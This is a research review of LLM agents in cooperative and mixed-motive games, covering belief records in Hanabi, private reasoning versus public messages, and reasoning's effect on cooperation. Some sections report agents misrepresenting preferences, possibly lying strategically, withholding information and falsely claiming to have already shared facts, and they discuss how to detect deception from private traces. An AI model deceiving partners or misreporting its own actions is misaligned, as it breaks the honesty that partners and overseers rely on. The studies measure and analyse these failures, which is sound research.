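The researchers also tried spreading the work over several calls. Sampling five replies and letting Grok-3-mini choose among them added 1.5 points on average with Watson but only 0.1 with Sherlock, where the replies tended to agree. Another version used a separate call to read the move history and guess why each player had acted. In two-player games this produced one score of 23 and a few below 10, and they dropped the call for that team size. A hint gives definite facts, but a guess about why it was given may be wrong, and a later call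 that relies on the guess as fact can lead to serious mistakes.

All four reasoning models scored lower with Mycroft, which has them use their own record, than with Sherlock. The average fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Mycroft, o4-mini averaged 11.3, roughly three points less than with Watson, the minimal prompt, although it had gained slightly from Watson to Sherlock.

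The comparison between Watson and Mycroft shows that these models could not fully replace the engine's bookkeeping with their own, even though the prompt listed every move since their last turn. It doesn't show that writing the record did harm, because Mycroft also takes away part of the accurate list that Watson supplies, the direct hints given to partners. Measuring the record's effect would require a version that withheld the same part of the list and asked for no record.

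Keeping the record also takes more tokens. For a small model that the researchers trained on Hanabi, Mycroft used about twice as many input tokens per turn as Sherlock and about a third more output tokens.

### Records kept by a program

The simplest remedy is to let a program keep the record when it can. *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) tests how far this works when players talk freely. The game is a two-player version of the travelling salesman problem. Both players see the same house, with a hallway between every pair of rooms, but each sees only their own coins in the hallways. They have to agree in writing on a path that visits every room once and returns to the start. Both receive the combined total, so the game is fully cooperative. If $w_A(e)$ and $w_B(e)$ are the players' coins in hallway $e$, the best path maximises $\sum_e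 (w_A(e) + w_B(e))$ over the hallways it uses.

The baseline agent, built on GPT-4o, writes a thought, a list of formal actions such as "suggest" and "agree", and a message to its partner. Its actions are added to a history that it sees on every later turn, but its thoughts are kept for less time. The agent often forgot what the players had told each other. In one game, it had mentioned only the 6 coins on the way to the children's room. When its partner asked about the other hallways, the agent wrote in its thought that it had already sent those numbers, and its message gave them for the first time with the words "As mentioned earlier".

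Jeknić and colleagues then added components one at a time. The first was a table of the partner's coins, which a separate language-model call filled in from the partner's messages. The next version replaced the action history with lists of the rooms agreed so far and the rooms remaining. A program updated both lists whenever the agent produced a "visit" action. The last version added an exact solver that computed the best path from the known coins. Each agent played 100 games with a copy of itself.

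| Agent | Games with a valid path | Games with the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | 28% |
| With a table of the partner's coins | 65% | 25% |
| With lists of agreed and remaining rooms as well | 86% | 17% |
| With a solver as well | 98% | 45% |

Agents with the lists included every room more often, but the share of best paths fell. A program can easily track which rooms have been included, but that doesn't make the path a good one. The version with lists also lost its action history and used a simpler format for thoughts, so the table doesn't show whether the lists alone caused either change.

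Getting information into the record is part of the difficulty. A Hanabi hint is a formal move, so the engine can update every player's knowledge without interpreting anything. Here, a language model had to find the coin numbers in ordinary sentences, and it struggled when a partner accepted a suggestion and then gave the coins available "from there". The lists of rooms also depended on the model, because the program changed them only when the agent declared that both players had agreed.

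Even an accurate list can commit the players to a poor decision, because the solver counts unknown coins as zero and cannot change the rooms already agreed on. Suppose the agent would collect 6 coins on the way to the attic and 5 on the way to the kitchen, and its partner has not yet mentioned 6 more coins on the way to the kitchen. The solver may rank the attic higher. If the players agree to go there first, the solver can only look for the best way to continue from the attic, even if the partner later mentions the other coins.

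The agent could revise a complete path, but it could not undo an earlier agreement recorded in its lists. This limitation mattered with human partners, some of whom explained an alternative route from a room that the players had already agreed on. In 50 games with people, the version with the solver found the best path 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the baseline.

### How errors enter a record and stay there

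Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade the accuracy of the Mycroft records from 0 to 1 against the engine's correct version. In five-player games, Grok-3-mini's records averaged 0.459 and o4-mini's own averaged 0.252. These grades are rough. In one case, o4-mini faulted a record for not shifting a player's cards after a discard, but the previous record had listed all of that player's cards as completely unknown, so shifting them would have changed nothing. The logged turns are better evidence of what goes wrong.

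On turn 10 of one game, o4-mini correctly recorded that its first card could not be yellow or a 2. The prompt for turn 15 included that record, but o4-mini's updated version listed yellow and 2 as possible again and omitted that several of its partners' cards could not be 1s. The agent then discarded its first card and justified this by saying that the card and its newest one were "equally unknown". This was false, since the hints had ruled out more possibilities for the first card.

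On the same turn, the agent made a second mistake, which its record does not explain. It wrote that no hint would give a teammate a safe play. But it could see that the next player's last card was the blue 2, the next card to play on the blue stack, and its record correctly showed that she knew the card was blue. A hint about 2s would have told her exactly what it was.

In a game played by Grok-3-mini, the agent opened by telling a partner which of his cards were 1s, judging by the token counts in the log. Its record on turn 6 omitted this hint, and it repeated the same entry unchanged on turn 11. By then, the prompt contained only the previous turn and the moves since, so the agent had no way to recover the hint. Its own opening hint may have been especially easy to lose, because the list of moves since its last turn covers only the other players.

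An error in a reasoning trace can cause more errors later in that trace, but it ends with the turn if the scaffold discards the text. If the agent keeps the error in a written record, it becomes a premise for the next turn and lasts until the agent sees something that contradicts it and notices the conflict.

Some false entries make that observation less likely. The sample record in Li and colleagues' paper omits a hallway between rooms 3 and 8 that is in their sample rules. Their trials used randomised maps, so this slip may never have affected a game. But an agent that trusted such a record would go from room 3 to room 8 through room 0, taking two moves instead of one. It would never try the direct route, so it would never learn that the route existed, and the team could still score 90. An invented hallway would be easier to correct, because the game rejects impossible moves with an explanation.

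Errors can also disappear from one turn to the next, though some may remain. In the sample Mycroft turn with the five missing cards, the agent recorded that all four of its partners knew they had no red cards. The agent could see that three of them held red cards, and no truthful hint could have ruled those out. It could account for every red card in the game, so it had probably recorded its own knowledge as its partners'. On its next turn, it listed red as possible again for three of the partners, but not for the fourth, who still held a red 1. The false entries did no harm because the team had no hint tokens on either turn.

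Free-form messages between agents can also make an error last. In the bomb game, agents sometimes announced moves that turned out to be impossible. Alpha, for instance, told the team that it was going to room 8, which it could not reach. A teammate who wrote this down would have a false entry in its written beliefs that Alpha's own observations could not correct. Li and colleagues warn that such messages can spread false beliefs quickly through a team.

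The model reads its record whether or not it is accurate, so even an inaccurate record can affect play. Better play is weak evidence that the record has improved. Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards based on the quality of its moves, and its Mycroft score rose from about 1.7 to 8.3. The training included no explicit reward for accurate records, so the score could have risen because the model chose better moves from records that were still wrong.

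A good move can also follow from a bad record. On turn 11, the Grok-3-mini agent hinted white to the partner whose entry was incomplete, and wrote that this "directly identifies" his white 1. According to the agent's record, he did not know the card's rank, so the hint would have told him only the colour. The claim was true because of the earlier hint about 1s, which was missing from the record. The agent may have expected him to guess the rank from the empty white stack, or may not have consulted the entry. Correcting the entry and running the turn again would show whether it affected the move, and researchers have made similar edits to agents' beliefs about their opponents.

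## Private reasoning and what the partner is told

A belief record helps the agent that wrote it, but a partner benefits only from what the agent sends or reveals through its moves. An agent may work out what its partner needs to know and then leave it out of the message. To study this, a researcher needs the private trace and the public message from each turn, and has to know who could read each one.

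### Two channels and the program between them

The game program usually separates the two texts by a label or a format. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues built three two-player dialogue games that differ in how they do this. In Air Balloon Survival, the players must agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon, and each has its own hidden values for the items. The prompt asks for a section headed "STRATEGIC REASONING", then a proposal and an argument. The program removes the reasoning section and forwards the rest to the partner. In one example, a player notes privately that swapping a book for a rope would make the offer better for itself, then tells its partner that it values the rope highly.

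In Deal or No Deal, the players exchange free-form messages about how to divide some items, and each then submits a secret proposal. The program forwards everything a player writes except text in square brackets, which mark the proposal. The format has no field for private reasoning, so the only reasoning hidden from the partner is what a reasoning model produces in its thinking stage.

Each agent in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* returns an action, a message and its reasoning on every turn. The program stores all three in that agent's own log and shows them to it on later turns. In games with communication, the program also copies the message into a public log. In games without communication, the agent still writes a message, but the other agent never sees it.

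When the trace is private, the partner can respond only to the agent's message and to whatever its move reveals. If the program also forwards the trace, the partner's reply can depend on it, so writing the trace becomes a move in the game. In Hanabi, this would break the rules, because a trace containing "The red 3 is playable and my partner does not know it" would tell the partner about a card without using a hint token. In a negotiation, a trace that lists how much the agent values each item would show the partner how little the agent might accept.

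An agent that expects its partner to read its trace has a reason to write it to influence the partner, so an observer cannot treat the trace as a private note. What the agent is told about its readers may therefore matter as much as who actually reads the trace. An experimenter could vary the two separately, by telling the agent that its trace is private or public and by forwarding the trace to the partner or withholding it. The first change would show whether the agent writes for an audience, and the second would show how the partner uses the extra information.

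### Sharing clues or guessing

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a block-sorting game to test whether agents pass on what they know. Two agents sort objects into four bins. Each has only some of the clues, such as that two objects belong in the same row, and can reach only the two bins on its own side and a shared area in the middle. On each turn, an agent can move an object, share a clue, ask about an object or pass. Their shared goal is to finish in as few turns as possible, and each message uses a turn.

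Peng and colleagues trained small open models on solutions from a planning program. One version of each model learned only the moves, while another also learned to write a reasoning trace first, using traces written by GPT-4o. The table gives the share of 300 new games that two copies of the same model solved.

| Communication allowed | Llama 3.1, no reasoning | Llama 3.1, reasoning | Qwen 2.5, no reasoning | Qwen 2.5, reasoning |
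|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing and asking | 27% | 59% | 27% | 45% |
| Sharing only | 26% | 37% | 8% | 17% |
| Asking, and sharing only in reply | 34% | 57% | 14% | 39% |
| None | 85% | 38% | 35% | 40% |

Reasoning raised success in every setting where the agents could communicate. Some of that gain may come from training on a stronger model's reasoning rather than from writing a trace during the game.

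Agents that neither reasoned nor communicated had the best result in the table. The game rejects an object placed in the wrong bin, so Llama 3.1 could keep trying until a placement worked. It took about twice as many turns as the best solution, and Peng and colleagues think it had memorised common patterns of moves. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that the players informed each other. Guessing would work much worse in Hanabi, where players lose a life for playing a wrong card.

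Even the agents that could both share and ask used their messages poorly. For Llama 3.1 with reasoning, about 60% of the shared clues were redundant. About 13% of its requests went unanswered, but it almost never answered with the wrong clue. A program that filtered out moves inconsistent with the rules, the clues or earlier messages raised its success rate from 59% to 89%. With the same filter, a pair in which one agent could only volunteer clues and the other could only ask and reply solved 41% of games. The second agent's clues never reached its partner, because it could share them only when asked and the first agent could not ask.

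The filtered agents also played 360 games with 30 people. Teams succeeded about as often with the silent agent (91%) as with the agent that could share and ask (92%), and took about as many turns. But games with the silent agent had nearly twice as many rejected placements, and participants found its behaviour more confusing. They also kept trying to communicate with it, about three times a game, although it never replied.

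### Reasoning, cost and language

A trace can also help an agent do what it told its partner it would do. Hakimov and colleagues compared models with their reasoning mode on and off in English, German and Italian. Two copies of a model played Deal or No Deal, Air Balloon Survival and Clean Up. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid, and the pair must arrange their objects identically. Scores run from 0 to 100 and, as in PLAYPEN, combine valid play with quality of play.

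Averaged over all games and languages, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 61.1 to 92.5, Claude 4's from 62.6 to 86.6 and Qwen-3's from 19.0 to 75.0. Llama's score fell from 35.7 to 15.1, but its reasoning version was a separate model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and this training may explain the drop.

Some of GPT-5's improvement came from keeping to agreements. In 20 English games of Deal or No Deal where the players shared a goal, GPT-5 without reasoning failed 11 times because a secret proposal conflicted with the split discussed in the messages. With reasoning, it failed this way once.

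One odd failure occurred in a German game that GPT-5 mini played without reasoning. Player A proposed to keep a flower and a shovel and give B four magnets, and B agreed. A then secretly requested the magnets, which were worthless to it, while B requested every item. The requests overlapped, so both scored zero. A may have submitted B's share by mistake, but nothing in the conversation explains B's request.

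GPT-5 cost almost four times as much to run with reasoning. (The paper's abstract calls this an increase of nearly 400%, which would mean almost five times the cost without reasoning.) Longer traces were not reliably better. Qwen-3 wrote almost four times as many tokens as most of the other models, but Claude scored higher overall. GPT-5 classified a sample of traces and labelled 60% of Qwen-3's as repeating a thought or an action at least three times, compared with 0.2% of Claude's.

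Models do not always reason in the language they use with their partner. Claude's traces matched the language of the game 84% of the time in both German and Italian. The open-weight models' traces matched only 6% of the time in German and 3% in Italian, because these models mostly reasoned in English. GPT-5 did not return its reasoning text, so Claude was the only commercial model in this comparison.

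Qwen-3 reasoned in English but still played well in other languages, averaging 74.8 in German and 72.0 in Italian, compared with 78.2 in English. English sometimes carried over into the public channel. With reasoning on, Nemotron, a small model that also reasoned in English, wrote its proposals in English during German games of Deal or No Deal, so the program aborted all of those games. Even when the public text is correct, a German-speaking user who opens the trace may find it written in another language.

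### Details that never reach the partner

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone. In the hardest, one agent sees a sequence of abstract shapes and must describe it so that the other can reproduce it. In another, one agent sees a map and directs a partner who can move but cannot see the map. In the third, the agents find the differences between two versions of a scene. In the fourth, they complete a grid in which one agent can place only Xs and the other only Os. In 100 attempts at each type of puzzle, the agents solved 34% of the shape puzzles, 55% of the map puzzles, 80% of the scene puzzles and 73% of the grid puzzles.

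In one scene puzzle, an agent submitted a pink flip-flop as a missing object, learned that this was wrong and submitted it again. It needed the names of the remaining items, but its partner described the remaining differences only as "some items near the towel". The logs contain screenshots of what each agent could see, but no record of what it had recognised. The partner may have identified the objects and failed to name them, or it may never have identified them. A private trace could help distinguish these cases.

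Agents can also withhold doubt. In some conversations, they sounded confident about images they had probably misread, and sometimes gave up a correct view when their partner disagreed. A partner who hears no uncertainty has little reason to check the claim, though the messages alone do not show that the agent was uncertain.

Unclear or redundant communication appeared in 63% of failed conversations and 42% of successful ones. The gap was larger for failure to use feedback, which appeared in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. GPT-4o both played the games and identified the errors, so these figures also depend on its judgement.

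Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions to both agents' prompts and ran 200 more games. The instructions told the agents to present guesses as guesses, express uncertainty, describe things by several distinguishing features, and explain their reasoning as well as their conclusions. This meant telling their partners some of what a private trace would contain. Average success rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. But the instructions also told the agents to analyse feedback and abandon failed strategies, so the experiment cannot show how much the fuller messages contributed.

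### Messages that would suit any partner

If messages carry no penalty, an agent can describe everything so that it leaves no details out. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 did this in a game where one player describes a highlighted shape and the other has to pick it out from 20. When people play this game repeatedly, they develop short names for the shapes, such as "the batman".

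Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and three levels of verbosity to find a capable player, running three sessions for each combination. They chose high reasoning and medium verbosity, with which GPT-5 identified 94% of the targets. They examined partner-specific wording only in this setting, so the study does not show whether reasoning makes messages more or less suited to a particular partner.

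In the main experiment, 45 pairs of agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, and human pairs in 99.8%. The second time a shape came up, people cut their description from 29 words to 15 on average, while agents cut theirs only from 72 to 69.

To check whether shared wording depended on a shared history, the researchers created artificial pairs by matching rounds from different pairs that had described the same shape. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were about seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. Agents wrote around 59 tokens per turn, so some overlap was almost inevitable and the measure could hardly have detected a difference. The agents' failure to shorten familiar descriptions is better evidence that they weren't adapting to a partner, although they had no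 explicit incentive to be brief.

Succeeding this way requires room for long messages. A Hanabi player who can name only a colour or a rank must choose the hint that will tell that partner the most at that moment.

In the same game, the describer also leaked private information into the public channel. Each shape had a two-letter label that the describer was forbidden to mention because it would give away the answer. The chosen setting produced no violations in the sweep, but in the main experiment a violation ended all 45 sessions, after about 20 rounds on average. A short pilot can therefore miss leaks that appear in longer games.

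### Omission, miscommunication and deception

An omission is a failure to send relevant information that the agent has. To identify one, a researcher must show that the agent had the information and that its partner lacked it and could have used it. The prompt shows what the agent received, and the trace may show whether it noticed. In the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, Nemotron often wrote in its traces that it did not know the other player's values, but it never asked for them in its 20 English games. Claude with reasoning described its values only in relative terms in all 20 of its games. It sometimes wrote that it did not want to reveal the exact numbers, although it had nothing to gain from secrecy. It still scored 94 out of 100, so this omission did little harm to the team's score.

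Changing the incentives can show whether an omission is strategic. GPT-5 with reasoning gave its exact values in 19 of 20 games when the players were maximising their combined score, but in none of 20 when each was maximising its own. It didn't misrepresent its preferences in either version.

Miscommunication means that the agent sends the wrong information by mistake or the partner misunderstands the message. Identifying it requires evidence of both what the sender knew and how the receiver interpreted the message. In an Italian game played by Qwen-3, one player truthfully listed its values and asked for its partner's. The partner's long trace shows that it mistook the sender's values for its own. It decided to save messages by submitting a proposal immediately, and requested only items that were worthless to it. The sender saw none of this reasoning and had to guess. Without the trace,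 the partner's silence would have looked like a refusal to cooperate.

False statements can also be mistakes. DeepSeek-v3.1 misrepresented its preferences in 9 of 20 cooperative games, often giving exact but wrong numbers and correcting them later. It also misrepresented them in 6 of 20 games where lying might have helped it. Since its false statements were no more common when it had something to gain, they were more likely mistakes than lies. Claude without reasoning misrepresented its preferences in one cooperative game and in five of the games where lying might have helped. That would fit strategic lying, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

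Calling a message deceptive requires evidence that the agent knew the truth and sent the message to make its partner believe something false. Neither a false message nor a selfish motive is enough. An agent can also mislead its partner deliberately with a true message, as in the Hanabi finesse, where one player lets another misread a hint to benefit the whole team. The strongest evidence of harmful deception would combine a trace containing a plan to mislead, a message that carries out the plan, and a change in behaviour when misleading no longer benefits the agent. A trace without such a plan would not rule out deception, because it may omit the model's motive.

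*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* records both the private reasoning and the public messages needed for part of this test. In its mixed-motive game, each agent does best by attacking while the other holds back, and any attack ends the game. When agents could communicate, their private reasoning focused more on signalling, reciprocity and maintaining trust. In their public messages, they announced intentions, proposed informal rules and appealed to shared gains, though some openly spoke of dominance or striking first. The private and public themes overlap broadly, but finding out whether each message matched the same agent's reasoning on that turn would require comparing the entries one by one.

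An attack ended 52 of the 80 games played without communication and 34 of the 80 played with it. The paper attributes the reduction to signalling and reciprocity, but what the messages said probably had almost no effect. Agents could read a message only in the following period, and the reported averages imply that all but about one attack in each version came in the first period, before the agents had read any messages. The difference probably came from expecting to communicate or from the changed prompt.

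This game offers almost no chance to observe successful deception, because if an agent promised peace and attacked in the same period, the game ended before its partner could read the promise. A better test would deliver each message before the partner chooses its action, then compare the sender's private reasoning with its promise and its move.

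## How asking for reasoning changes cooperation

Asking an agent for a reasoning trace changes the prompt, so it can change the agent's moves as well as elicit reasons for them. An experimenter who asks for a trace to learn why an agent cooperates may make it cooperate less. Detecting this effect requires running the same model in the same game with and without the request. Some of the best-known studies compare a reasoning model with a differently trained one, so they can't separate the effect of the trace from the effect of training. Most of the evidence comes from mixed-motive games.

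### What a contribution costs

In a public goods game with N players, let each start with an endowment e and let player i contribute $c_i$. If the organiser multiplies the pot by α, player i ends the round with

$\pi_i = e - c_i + \dfrac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$.

In a game with four players, each starts with 20 units, and whatever they contribute is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If all four give everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player gets 32. If all four keep everything, each has 20. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player gets 24. The free-rider also has the original 20, for a total of 44.

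Each unit a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. The other three players gain 0.4 each, so the group gains 0.6 overall. A player who cares only about their own score in this round should therefore contribute nothing. An agent can work this out with very little arithmetic, and one that contributes without doing so might stop contributing once it does.

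### GPT-4o with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4o with 100 trials per condition. Each of four players had 100 points and chose whether to give all or none of them to a pot, which the organiser doubled. The prompt gave the model the payoffs but no goal, and described everything else as uncertain, including future interaction and which strategies were preferable.

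Without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. When the prompt required five or six reasoning steps before the choice, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In another condition, the prompt contained the model's first answer followed by the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered the contribution rate by 57.7%, to roughly 41%.

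Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, but both prompts did more than add a trace. The step-by-step prompt required a structured list of a fixed length, and the researchers prompted the model again whenever it wrote the wrong number of steps. The reflection condition used plain text, so the format can't explain both results. However, asking for a second answer may suggest that something was wrong with the first. The experiment shows that these two prompts changed GPT-4o's play, but not whether a brief, free explanation would have done the same.

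One trace suggests how asking for reasoning might change cooperation. In a trial with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and finally accounted for uncertainty and maximised self-interest. The prompt didn't mention self-interest, so the model introduced that goal while reasoning, and keeping the points is the better way to meet it. A single trace can't show that this happened in the other trials. Stating the goal in both conditions would be a simple way to test this explanation.

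### Models trained to reason

Li and Shirado also compared pairs of models from five families, with 100 trials for each model in each of six games. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives double.

| Models compared | Points given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributions in the public goods game |
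|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 49.6, then 42.0 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 47.3, then 29.7 | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 48.8, then 27.6 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off, then on | 41.0, then 32.1 | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off, then on | 50.0, then 9.9 | 100%, then 0% | 64%, then 0% |

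The first three rows compare differently trained models. OpenAI trained o1 to reason, and that training could have changed how it treats other players even when it writes very little. The Claude and Qwen rows are closer to a controlled test because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The size of the effect also differs most between these two rows. Claude cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, while Qwen stopped cooperating entirely with reasoning on. But both models were trained to use their thinking mode, so the comparison measures the effect of the trace together with any habits they learned for that mode.

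The remaining three games tested whether models would pay to punish unfair behaviour. When a partner had failed to return a gift, the reasoning version punished less often in all five families. When the victim was someone else, punishment fell from 98% with GPT-4o to 59% with o1, but rose slightly with reasoning in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. The smallest offer a model would accept also rose in some families and fell in others. Reasoning reduced giving much more consistently than it reduced punishment.

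Li and Shirado had groups of four GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. These numbers match the group's total gain over keeping everything, which could be at most 4,000. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at 57.5% and settled below half. GPT-4o gave less as it met free-riders, while o1 gave somewhat more. An agent's reasoning can therefore affect how its partners play, even when their prompts and models haven't changed.

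### Public goods with rewards and fines

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, each with its own shared pot. Members of the sanctioning group then received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The other group had no such stage. The researchers ran most models five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once because of the cost.

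The four models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and always gave more than five. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini had the lowest average and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Humans in the experiment the study was based on averaged 18.3, but they relied mostly on punishment, while the models preferred rewards.

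This study did not compare how models played with and without a reasoning trace. Its prompt asked every model to write its reasoning before its contribution, so Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model, wrote a trace too. The gap between the models must come from some other difference, such as their training or the hidden thinking that reasoning models do before they answer.

The study also makes two smaller comparisons, each of which holds the model fixed. The first varies o3-mini's reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort result comes from one run. About 30% of contributions in that run were still five tokens or fewer, and agents earned less per round than at low effort.

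The second comparison comes from a check on wording, in which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a community project. The new prompt also asked for the contribution before the reasoning. Llama gave 18.8 tokens on average, almost the same as before, so its generosity probably did not depend on writing a reason just before each contribution. However, its history still included its reasons from earlier rounds. With the new prompt, the share of o1-mini's contributions that were five tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%. The cause of this fall is unclear because each model played this version only once and the wording and order changed together.

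### Newer results

Later results are mixed on whether reasoning lowers cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found, and a pair of Gemini models showed almost no difference between standard and thinking modes. The two studies used different games and prompts, which may explain the reversal. Even so, the newer results are evidence against a general rule that reasoning models cooperate less.

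Agents that write no reasoning trace don't always cooperate or behave consistently either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it wrote no reasoning, however much of the game's history its prompt contained. But across a wider set of models and games, cooperation without reasoning varied greatly between runs and collapsed with some random seeds. Average cooperation rates can hide this variation. A prompt that elicits a trace may make an agent's behaviour more regular without changing how much it cooperates on average.

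### A test with similarity scores

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how a trace relates to a choice. The researchers gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. Players earned 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 3 and the other earned 0. The researchers also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times.

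A score like this can make cooperation the better choice if the agent treats it as the probability that its partner will choose the same action. Suppose the partner matches the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s on average, and defecting is worth 1 because the partner defects either way. Cooperation is therefore better when s is above one half. Many decision theorists disagree, holding that an agent should ignore the correlation because its choice doesn't cause its partner's.

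When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every similarity score. Six of the other eight models defected at 0% and moved to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of cases, but returned to defection at 100%. In one trace at 100%, it reasoned that an identical player would also see that defecting was the better reply, so both would defect.

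Kundu and colleagues then ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest level, they also changed the prompt to ask only for a decision. Gemini behaved much the same with and without reasoning, cooperating more as the score rose. The main difference was that cooperation increased sharply near the 50% threshold at high effort and more gradually at low effort.

This comparison uses the same model throughout, and its result is very different from GPT-4o's in the public goods game. The goal may explain the difference. Kundu and colleagues told Gemini to maximise its own points in every condition, while GPT-4o had to infer an aim and may have settled on a selfish one when it reasoned. The games and models also differ, so this explanation needs a separate test.

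A trace can also affect cooperation by influencing the agent that reads it. In another experiment, models judged how similar a future partner was to them from its answers to sets of test questions, its explanations of those answers, or both. The players later saw only the resulting score. For a set of difficult exam questions, a score based on how often the models' answers agreed led to an average payoff of 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection. The average was 1.57 when the models judged from explanations alone and 1.41 when they judged from answers alone. Explanations made partners seem more alike than their answers justified, and so increased cooperation. On questions about decision theory, however, answers alone led to slightly higher payoffs.

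### Counting the reasons in a trace

To find out why the models cooperated, Kundu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, to label each trace with the justifications it contained. The researchers chose the 17 possible labels in advance, including maximising one's own score, maximising the combined score, evaluating trust, avoiding risk and superrationality. Superrationality here means reasoning that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision, and choosing accordingly. A trace could receive several labels.

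Maximising one's own score was an important consideration for every model at every level of similarity. Superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces, while maximising the combined score rarely appeared. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the models cooperated in significant part because they believed it was best for themselves. This conclusion fits the instruction to maximise their own points and is a reasonable description of the traces.

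The counts don't show that these reasons caused the choices, because a trace that only repeated the prompt's statement about similarity would contain them too. A higher score could make both such text and cooperation more likely without the text causing the cooperation.

Gemini's cooperation followed much the same pattern when it wrote no reasoning, so the written argument was not necessary for the behaviour. Gemini may have reached the same conclusion internally, or responded to the high scores for some other reason. Gemini and Claude also cooperated in response to high scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses. A sound calculation would have ignored those scores, because coin tosses are no evidence about how a partner will decide.

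The same reason can also accompany opposite moves. At 50% similarity, the two moves have equal expected value under the calculation above. This tie appears in two traces from Kimi K2.6. The model cooperated in one because the similarity made mutual cooperation attainable, and defected in the other because defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong. A judge would be right to label both traces as reasoning about correlated decisions, but that label can't explain why the moves differed.

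Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' data show the same problem on a larger scale. They used GPT-4o to sort traces into 15 strategies. When agents explained which group they had joined, economic reasons such as maximising their payoff appeared in 94.5% of traces, both from models whose cooperation grew and from the model whose cooperation collapsed. Appeals to cooperation distinguished them much better, appearing in about 92% of explanations for contributions from the models whose cooperation grew and 28% from the model whose cooperation collapsed. But some labels partly describe the move itself. An agent that contributes nothing can hardly explain its choice without saying it intends to benefit from what others give.

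A stronger test is whether a reason appears when the fact it refers to changes the behaviour. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared a baseline with a setting where actions were public, and coded each response for mentions of reciprocity or reputation. For GLM 5.3, whose full trace was available, in most settings the responses that endorsed the relevant reason accounted for most of the difference in behaviour. This links the reason to the change more closely than an overall count does, though making actions public could still have prompted both.

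The approach also showed that GLM 5.3 differed noticeably from other models when deciding whether to give preferred tasks to a counterparty involved with video games, though its traces did not clearly give that involvement as the reason. Counting the reasons in the traces would have missed this influence. Closed models returned only summaries of their reasoning, which varied less with the setting, so counting the reasons in them would be even less informative.

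### Shared and conflicting payoffs

One explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps an agent find the move that best serves its goal. Reasoning should then increase cooperation when the players' interests align and reduce it when an agent can gain by free-riding. This would explain why reasoning models did better in Hanabi but worse in public goods games. It also fits Akata and colleagues' finding that predicting a partner's move helped more in the Battle of the Sexes than in the prisoner's dilemma.

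Kundu and colleagues' other games support this explanation, because the models' behaviour changed with the game while the models, the instruction to maximise their own points and the request for reasoning stayed the same. In the stag hunt, two players each choose between a hare, which is a safe option, and a stag, which is worth much more but only if both choose it. Without a similarity score, the models often chose the stag but almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. In a three-player public goods game, where one similar partner is not enough because both other players have to cooperate, most models cooperated much less than they did in the prisoner's dilemma at the same similarity scores.

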